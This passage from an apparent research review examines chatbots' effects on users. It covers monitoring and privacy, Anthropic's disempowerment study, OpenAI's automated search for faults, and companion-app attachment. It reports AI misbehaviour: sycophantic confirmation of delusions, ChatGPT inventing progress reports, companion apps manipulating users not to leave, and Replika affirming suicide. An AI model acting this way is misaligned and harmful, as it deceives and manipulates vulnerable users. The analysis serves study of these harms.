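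Morrin and colleagues think that text alone will never be enough, because two people can write almost the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They would ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strong their urge to continue is, then find out how they slept. They also propose that clinicians report suspected cases and that consenting patients donate their transcripts, linked to their health records where possible. Researchers could then estimate how often particular patterns precede a hospital admission, which cannot be estimated from collections of cases already known to have ended badly.

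### The privacy objection

All of this requires someone, or some program, to read conversations that people believed were private. The Pulitzer Center's investigation opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The 18 users interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* often turned to chatbots with worries that felt too shameful or too small to bring to friends. One said they felt no shame with a chatbot but couldn't help feeling judged by a person. Participants expected privacy that the law doesn't guarantee.

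The objection is partly practical. If people learn that a stranger may read their chats, some will stop mentioning suicide, and those who cannot afford a therapist may have nobody else to tell. Monitoring could then reduce the warning signs in the data without making anyone safer.

False alarms are common when a condition is rare, and they add to the harm. A novelist may find that a reviewer has read her murder scene. A mistaken visit from the police is far worse, and even a justified one can end badly. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with serious mental illness who believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Taylor's father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police,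 but the risk to users' physical safety is another reason not to.

A response that seems gentler, such as ending the chat, can also backfire. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that an abrupt stop is harmless, because people who leave therapy early tend to do worse and a dropped call can interrupt a crisis line's efforts to calm someone. Their evidence comes from human services, so the effect of a chatbot ending a conversation is still unclear.

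Defenders of monitoring have three main replies. The first is aggregate analysis, in which software labels conversations and staff see mainly totals. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look for harmful replies across millions of conversations, including problems visible only in subtle shifts of tone. If OpenAI had found this way that ChatGPT was agreeing with people far too much, it could have corrected the model for everyone without learning Brooks's name. But aggregate analysis would not have reached Brooks himself. It also leaves some of the privacy problem in place, because a stored label such as "possible psychosis" is sensitive even if nobody keeps the words that prompted it.

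Trusted Contact answers more of the objection because users consent in advance, choosing who should hear about a crisis. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and receives no transcript. A person reviews every alert before it goes out, though OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. The weakness is enrolment, which NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found may be hard for someone in crisis to manage. People who feel well have little reason to look for the feature, and the loneliest users may have no one to name.

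The remaining reply is to have staff read a conversation only when the danger looks serious. This keeps most users' conversations private, but a threshold that strict will usually miss the early weeks of a spiral, when help would be easiest to give. It makes more sense to set a different threshold for each response. Adler suggests nudging people in very long sessions to start a fresh chat. If a run of flagged replies triggered a nudge like that, no person would have to read anything, and a mistake would only briefly irritate the user. Staff should need stronger evidence to read a conversation, and stronger evidence still to contact a relative or the police.

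The privacy objection doesn't apply to acting on Brooks's own report, because he had asked OpenAI to read his conversations and sent excerpts. The company could have helped him without a new classifier or any access he hadn't offered, as long as its support team knew where to send his email.

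## Anthropic's study of conversations that users rated highly

Allan Brooks eventually realised that ChatGPT had misled him, and he complained. A user who never realises they were misled has no reason to complain and may even rate the conversation highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude was weakening people's own judgement, then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Anthropic supplied the data and employed two of the four authors.

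### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated each of three types of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

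Suppose Ruth's sister forgets her birthday, and Ruth asks Claude what to make of it.

| Type of potential | What could go wrong | In Ruth's case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude states as fact that her sister did it on purpose | Claude confirms a delusion |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude's sense of right and wrong replaces the user's | Claude declares that her sister doesn't deserve forgiveness | The user trusts only Claude's moral judgement |
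| Action distortion | Claude makes choices that should express the user's values | Claude writes an angry message, and Ruth sends it unchanged | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

Only actions on value-laden matters count as action distortion. For example, submitting a science paper that Claude wrote is rated "none", while submitting an ethics paper that Claude wrote is rated "mild".

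The team also rated four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, such as a crisis or bereavement; attachment to Claude; reliance on it to get through the day; and authority projection, in which the user treats Claude as a superior. None is disempowering by itself, and people often have good reason to treat an expert as an authority. But the more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation showed disempowerment potential.

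### How Claude labelled the conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without researchers reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly technical or in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 of 1,499,397 (about 7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these against written guidelines and described the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases in place of real quotations. The researchers saw only the rates and summaries.

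To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each conversation was rated on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would fail it only in severe cases. With only one human rater, there is also no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

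Fifty conversations are also too few to establish how often the classifier wrongly labels something severe. Even if it made no such mistake in the sample, its true error rate could be nearly 6%. Since 7% of conversations reached the classifier, that rate would produce false alarms in about 0.4% of all conversations, several times the reported rate of severe potential for any of the three types of distortion. The real error rate is probably much lower, but this check can't establish that. The small model also made the opposite error, screening out about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

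### How common the patterns were

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives approximate rates for each level.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
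| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Among severe cases, reality distortion potential is the most common problem and action distortion potential the least common. Including moderate cases reverses that order, with action distortion potential in about 1 in 114 conversations and reality distortion potential in about 1 in 208. The most common concern is then people asking Claude what to do or write, rather than people losing touch with reality.

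Oddly, moderate cases are rarer than severe ones in the authority row. This may be partly because the classifier also flagged some users who did the opposite of what it was meant to detect and made Claude call *them* "Master".

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use Claude, and it would fall if their number doubled, even if nobody were better off. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

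Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team looked for a trend in 563,612 rated ones from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around then, but the increase was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal topics isn't the whole explanation either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The team couldn't separate these possibilities.

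### Ratings and later regret

About 80% of the rated conversations had a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential in all three categories. Developers who train on thumbs-up data, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update, could therefore encourage the replies that this study treats as a risk.

The team then looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. In some conversations, people reported sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Users rated conversations with signs of distorted actions well below average.

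This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Nobody rated the same conversation before and after acting on it, so the study doesn't show people changing their minds. Expressions of regret were also among the classifier's criteria, and people who tell Claude they regret listening to it can be expected to click thumbs-down. Someone who sent Claude's message and was glad they did would not normally appear in this group. Ratings were also low where users seemed to have adopted values that weren't their own, but the team had found no clear example to test that classifier on.

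The result for false beliefs is more troubling, because people who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. In the December sample, some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most went on believing them. Asking users a month later whether they were happy with the advice, as Anderson and colleagues propose, might reveal that someone regrets a message to a sister. But a user who still believes that his neighbours are spying on him would say the advice was excellent, so detecting that harm requires someone to check whether the belief is true.

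All these comparisons rely on people who chose to leave a rating. Suppose 1,000 users get candid advice about a relationship and 1,000 get flattering advice, and 800 in each group are pleased. If 2% of both the pleased and displeased users in the candid group leave a rating, the candid advice gets 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 80% positive. If flattery makes pleased users twice as likely to leave a rating, the flattering advice gets 32 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 89% positive, even though it pleased no more people. Rating a conversation also sends its full text to Anthropic, which may discourage people from rating especially private conversations.

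Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so it can't be explained just by people enjoying conversations about relationships more than ones about debugging. But the researchers can't tell how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

A further experiment did not depend on which users chose to rate their conversations. The team wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that scored highest on a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies by much. Ordinary preference training may therefore not make disempowerment much worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

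### Whether people should be free to defer

Autonomy is worth measuring because someone can do well on other measures without making any of her own decisions. Suppose Ruth now asks Claude about everything. Claude tells her to rejoin the choir, writes her messages to her sister and chooses her dinner. The advice is good, so she sees more people and feels less lonely, and her scores on the loneliness and socialising questionnaires improve. She also clicks thumbs-up every evening. Only the action distortion scale would detect a problem, and her case would probably be rated severe.

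It isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. But Claude may be mistaken about what Ruth wants, and she would struggle to notice if she no longer works it out for herself. Sharma and colleagues also think small mistakes can compound, because each choice that doesn't suit her shapes the circumstances of the next. They compare this to how people "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades.

An obvious objection is that sensible people delegate decisions all the time, to doctors, accountants and friends with better taste. In one of the study's examples, a tired user who hasn't eaten by the afternoon has a report due at five and asks the model to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The study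 classes only the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model strongly favoured it. Many people would also prefer the first reply, because someone who is too hungry to think can reasonably choose to let a model plan the next hour, and handing the decision back ignores that choice.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that deference is neither harmful in itself nor necessarily a sign of disempowerment, and that their results on ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either, since a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars may be just as able to live by his values. Disempowerment depends on whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values. On this view, disempowerment potential doesn't prove harm but is a reason for safeguards,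 just as medicine has ethical training and rules about consent because doctors have great influence over patients' choices.

This is a good defence of the definition, but it makes the rates harder to interpret. If Claude's choices suit Ruth, she isn't disempowered under the study's definition, but the classifier still flags her. The team found signs of actual harm in only about one in 50 of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, and in about one in ten of those with reality distortion potential. Those shares are probably too low, because few people return to a chat to report that the advice went badly. But we can't tell from the transcripts whether most of the other people who delegated were harmed or just saved time.

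Autonomy can't be the only goal. Sharma and colleagues say that safety should come first when someone is in acute crisis, and that trying to empower the person could do harm if it delays help.

Anthropic has since surveyed about 2,000 Claude users directly about their lives. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, found that wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), the survey measured life satisfaction, sense of competence, relationships and self-knowledge, which includes how well people understand their own decisions. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), adds that people who used AI more deliberately, and felt in control of their use, did better on all four. The link was strongest for self-knowledge (correlation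 0.36).

That gives some support to the idea that staying in charge is associated with a better life, but people rated both themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as thoughtful will tend to report deliberate use and good self-knowledge, whether or not she has either. Six months later, the 624 people who answered again felt slightly less competent, while the other three measures hardly changed. Those who had increased their use of Claude felt slightly more competent, so heavier use is not an obvious cause of the drop. The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

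Anthropic has also trained Claude to be less sycophantic. It examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained Claude on artificial conversations based on situations in which it had tended to flatter people about their relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude should therefore confirm fewer false beliefs, but this training does less to reduce delegation, since even a perfectly candid chatbot could write every message Ruth sends. In its January summary, Anthropic acknowledged that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often ask for scripts and verdicts and Claude provides them.

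### OpenAI's search without a list of harms

Anthropic's researchers decided which harms to look for before they ran their classifiers, as OpenAI did with its taxonomies of sensitive conversations. A fixed list lets researchers count the same harms every month, but it will miss problems that nobody thought to include. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such problems.

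OpenAI uses a reasoning model to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. The model describes the fault and quotes the evidence, and similar cases are then grouped by the models. The method covers millions of conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

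Some of the faults would be hard to anticipate. ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have just continued. In another case it promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. It also coached someone who wanted to make a girl cry. None of these faults clearly belongs on a list built around psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and a reviewer would recognize the repeated question as a fault only by reading the replies together.

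OpenAI checked the judges in two ways. It built a test set from real conversations and conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour, then compared the judges' severity scores, from 0 to 7, with human experts' labels. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than the older models o3 and o1 did, and was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But OpenAI had given the test set a higher proportion of bad behaviour than ordinary use, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false alarms in live use.

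The other check tested whether the judges could detect known differences between models. From conversations alone, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched public feedback and OpenAI's own tests. The match shows that the judges respond to real differences, but not that they correctly identify faults nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones OpenAI most wants to find.

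The method's main weakness is that it only examines conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Sometimes that happens because ChatGPT has done its job, for example by telling Ruth that the budget in her grant application doesn't add up, but the judges can dismiss those cases. The larger problem is that Sharma and colleagues' results suggest many harmful conversations leave people pleased, and the search would miss these. It might have found Brooks, who grew frightened as well as certain, but it would probably miss someone who is delighted when ChatGPT tells him he is a prophet. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found faults that users didn't seem to notice, but only in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. OpenAI could also give the judges a random sample of conversations that ended happily, though they would then need some other sign of harm to look for.

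## Companion apps: longer use, attachment and loneliness

Companion apps offer friendship and romance, so a long conversation may mean that a user is getting what she came for, but it may also mean that the chatbot persuaded her to stay when she tried to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye.

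Many users say goodbye before leaving a chat. Researchers found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in nearly 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app can often detect when its most involved users want to stop.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The researchers audited six widely used apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The average was 31.2% across all six apps and 37.4% without Flourish.

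The audit doesn't establish why the apps replied this way. Users write the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive boyfriend in a role-play may cling because a user wrote him that way. That explanation doesn't fit Replika, which gives each user a single companion. Flourish was the only one of the six apps without paid extras, which is consistent with the idea that making money from engagement encourages clinging, but one contrasting app is not much evidence.

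To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie. They had 1,161 people chat with it for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies (the neutral one was worded slightly differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

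| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
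| Surprise at leaving so soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim of neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. The hint had the largest effect, increasing the average number of messages about sixteenfold, partly because hardly anyone keeps writing after a polite goodbye. The increase was about three messages and 82 seconds. If this happened to Ruth every evening, she would spend about eight more hours a year in the chat, but she might soon learn that what the chatbot hints at is rarely worth hearing.

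In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a neutral goodbye (57 out of 100 in both groups), but they were much more curious (68 against 51). Enjoyment therefore does not explain why people stayed. The length of the earlier conversation, five minutes or fifteen, made no difference. Guilt explained none of the effect, but anger helped explain the extra messages after the more forceful replies, as some people wrote back to object.

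De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users stayed polite, including one who replied "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

The experiments are good evidence that an app can increase use without making people enjoy it more. They don't show that the extra minutes did harm, because the researchers didn't measure wellbeing. The researchers also paid people to chat and told them when to say goodbye, so participants may have had no pressing reason to leave.

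User complaints probably wouldn't solve the problem. People who read the restraining or needy replies were much more inclined to quit the app, but the hint had no such effect. An operator that removed only the replies that put users off would keep the hint, which was the most effective. It would learn more from counting how often people have to say goodbye twice than from complaints.

### Heavy use and companionship on Character.AI

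Zhang and colleagues' study of 1,131 Character.AI users, first published in June 2025, measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive scored 0.27 higher. People who named companionship as their main use scored 0.48 lower than others who used Character.AI about as intensively.

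The positive link between intensity and wellbeing is weaker support for heavy use than it seems. The intensity scale covers time spent, the number of chatbots someone talks to and how emotionally connected they feel to the chatbots, so it partly measures enthusiasm. The link disappeared among the 237 people who shared chat logs. It was also absent among people who came mainly for companionship. In a model that allowed the link to differ between groups, each step up in intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 higher for everyone else, but 0.01 lower (0.30 − 0.31) for the companionship group.

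People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but chatbot companionship didn't appear to make up for the friends they lacked. The link between a small social network and low wellbeing was about as strong among companionship users as among others. Users sought emotional support in 80% of the shared chat sessions, and romantic role-play appeared in 68%. The volunteers chose which chats to share, so these rates may not be typical.

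A single survey can't establish whether using chatbots for companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek them out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for company and confide in them more a year later, even after adjusting for how much they had done so before. People who start using chatbots for entertainment may therefore come to use them for companionship.

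Earlier use had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later. The researchers instead found small indirect links, which they calculated by multiplying the steps in a chain. For example, people whose current chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 more wellbeing, so the indirect link is

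−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

That is 0.02 standard deviations, one fifth the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial that paid people to give up AI.

The researchers measured intensive use in the first survey and companionship use in the second, so they can establish that intensive use came first. They can't establish the order of the steps that lead to lower wellbeing, because they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. Suppose that between the surveys Ruth moves to a new city, where she sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to a chatbot in the evenings. Her answers would look as if the chatbot had displaced time with other people, even though it hadn't. Asking about contact in both surveys would at least show whether it had fallen. With three surveys, researchers could check whether heavier chatbot use came before the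 fall in contact, and whether that fall came before the drop in wellbeing, though something else could still have caused all three changes.

The follow-up also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users were less likely to return, while unhappy people were more likely to. The researchers adjusted for this but could only partly correct for differences they had not measured.

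### Wanting to return without liking it more

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by assigning people to different chatbots. Kirk and colleagues did this in a four-week trial of warmer and cooler versions of one model. They based the trial on a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may want each cigarette as much as ever while enjoying it less and less.

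The researchers extracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it at different strengths. At full strength, the model joked, claimed experiences of its own and expressed a personal interest in the user. The table compares the warm versions with the cool ones.

| Measure | Difference on a 100-point scale | Change over the month |
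|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (liking) | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (wanting) | +6.0 | Sadness rose in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | The feeling declined in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
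| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 | The lift from warm versions shrank |

Fading excitement is not worrying by itself, since it also happens in good marriages. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned that people felt sadder about parting while also feeling less understood. But much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to that loss rather than a craving that had built up over the month.

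At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, about twice the rate among people who had talked to it only once. Researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to these two groups, but the choice is useful evidence because saying goodbye took extra time, while answering a questionnaire item takes almost none.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers call this a sign of dependency forming, but it is a trend in ratings, not a diagnosis of addiction. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people would show both. The 23% figure is therefore not evidence that wanting and liking diverge more often than chance would predict. The comparison between versions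 is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cool one, and for every 11 given warm, emotional conversations instead of cool, political ones.

Attachment and appeal both peaked when warmth was at half strength, and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28 on the same scale, a little over halfway from neutral to the peak. A company that made its chatbot slightly warmer would probably see its ratings rise, and would have little reason to stop before attachment peaked.

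Warmth increased people's desire for AI company but had no detectable effect on their wellbeing over the four weeks. The trial doesn't show how people would have done without a chatbot, or how often they would have come back if they hadn't been paid.

### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

People who praise companion apps often describe relief during or straight after a conversation, and experiments suggest that it is real. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to different fifteen-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after.

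| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Texting another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Talking to an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the AI companion or to a human stranger reduced loneliness by about 7 points. The change after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. People who talked to the companion had expected less relief than they got, so low expectations may stop some lonely people from trying one. In further experiments, feeling heard by the chatbot was the main explanation for the drop in loneliness.

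These groups were small, and about half of the 601 people recruited had failed a comprehension check, although the results held when the researchers included them. A stranger is also a fairly weak comparison, since human company can offer more than fifteen minutes of texting with another paid participant. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and newer models hold much better conversations.

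Talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while without any lasting improvement. The same team ran a week-long experiment in which people talked to a companion every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that each conversation continued to help, but the benefits didn't accumulate. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with warm models. A lonely person may reasonably want relief that lasts only for an evening, just as someone with a chronic headache may want a painkiller that doesn't cure it. But the relief could do harm if it makes the person less likely to call a friend.

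Longer trials give different results depending on the comparison. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either used a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, which could be a benefit or a sign that something was missing. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing and sense of connection to their university, compared with students who received no app. Any daily activity might have produced some of that benefit.

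He also disputes the finding that texting a fellow student works better than texting a chatbot, because the students had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. These objections are fair if the aim is a strict comparison of human and artificial conversation. But for someone who wants to be less lonely, the possibility of meeting the other person is part of what makes human company better.

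Average effects can also hide large benefits for a few people. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 student Replika users in which 30 volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can tell what would have happened without it, but preventing even a few suicides could outweigh many hours of wasted time. But Scientific American reports that when another user asked Replika whether it would be good to kill themselves, it replied, "it would, yes". In 2023, the company said on its safety page that it had trained its models to respond more safely.

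Users in romantic relationships with chatbots describe both benefits and harms, sometimes within the same relationship. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) followed 16 young adults through interviews and diaries. Participants described comfort, validation and sometimes a useful addition to professional treatment, but also excessive attachment and an altered sense of reality. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) uses interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community to examine why the same technology leads to such different outcomes. Researchers can't answer that question with a single average wellbeing score, because it combines the people a companion helps with those it harms.

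### Grief after an update

Attachment also gives a company power over its users, because the company can change or remove the companion at any time. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some experienced the change as a romantic rejection. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users reacted similarly, although the company had announced the new model in advance.

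*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

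To test whether people were grieving or merely disappointed, De Freitas reports, the researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. Of the losses they were asked about, only that of a beloved pet ranked higher. They felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in their lives. The strong reaction to GPT-5 may therefore have come from a minority, which would fit OpenAI's finding that emotional use is concentrated among few users.

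Within hours of GPT-4o's removal, thousands of users posted petitions and testimonials in protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the reaction, but forum posts can't show how common such grief is or how long it lasts. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than most, and an unpopular change gives unhappy users a reason to write. The classifications also describe people's language, not their clinical condition.

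*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that some users try to preserve a companion against such changes by writing detailed instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another AI service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined posts from five companion forums and found that a companion can currently disappear without a farewell. It proposes that companies design endings with users' grief in mind.

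### Whether attachment is a harm

Psychologists disagree about whether users' bonds with companion apps are attachments in the technical sense. In attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, the bond has four signs: a person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, suffers when separated from it, turns to it for comfort in distress, and draws enough security from it to go out and do other things. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four, but concedes that evidence for the last is tentative. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction, though the reviewers accept that the bonds can be personally meaningful.

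The fourth sign matters most for wellbeing. Ruth's attachment is doing her good if her evening chats give her the confidence to phone her sister, but not if they make the call seem unnecessary. Asking Ruth how close she feels to her chatbot won't show which is happening.

An operator would measure different things depending on which view it took.

| View of attachment | What the operator would measure | What would count as a problem |
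|---|---|---|
| A harm | How many users are attached, and how strongly | Any increase in attachment |
| A risk factor | Attachment, together with updates, outages, manipulative goodbyes and contact with other people | Attached users losing touch with people, or faring worse than others after a change |
| Neither | Wellbeing and social contact among all users | A decline in either, whether or not users are attached |

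Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best available test of whether attachment is harmful in itself, because it randomly assigned people to warm or cool versions of a chatbot. Those given the warm versions became more attached than those given the cool ones, but their wellbeing was no worse. This counts against treating every sign of attachment as harm. However, the trial lasted a month and increased sadness at parting by only six points out of 100, so it doesn't settle what happens to someone who has felt closer to Replika than to her friends for three years.

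Grief is also weak evidence that attachment is harmful. People grieve when their dogs die, but few conclude that they should never have had a dog. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He thinks the danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt the users who are attached.

That makes attachment a risk factor, which fits the evidence better than the other two views. The strongest reactions to updates came from people who described the chatbot as an attachment figure, so an operator that ignored attachment would not know which users its next update was likely to hurt. But the Reddit study can't rule out that those people were already more vulnerable, perhaps because they had fewer friends.

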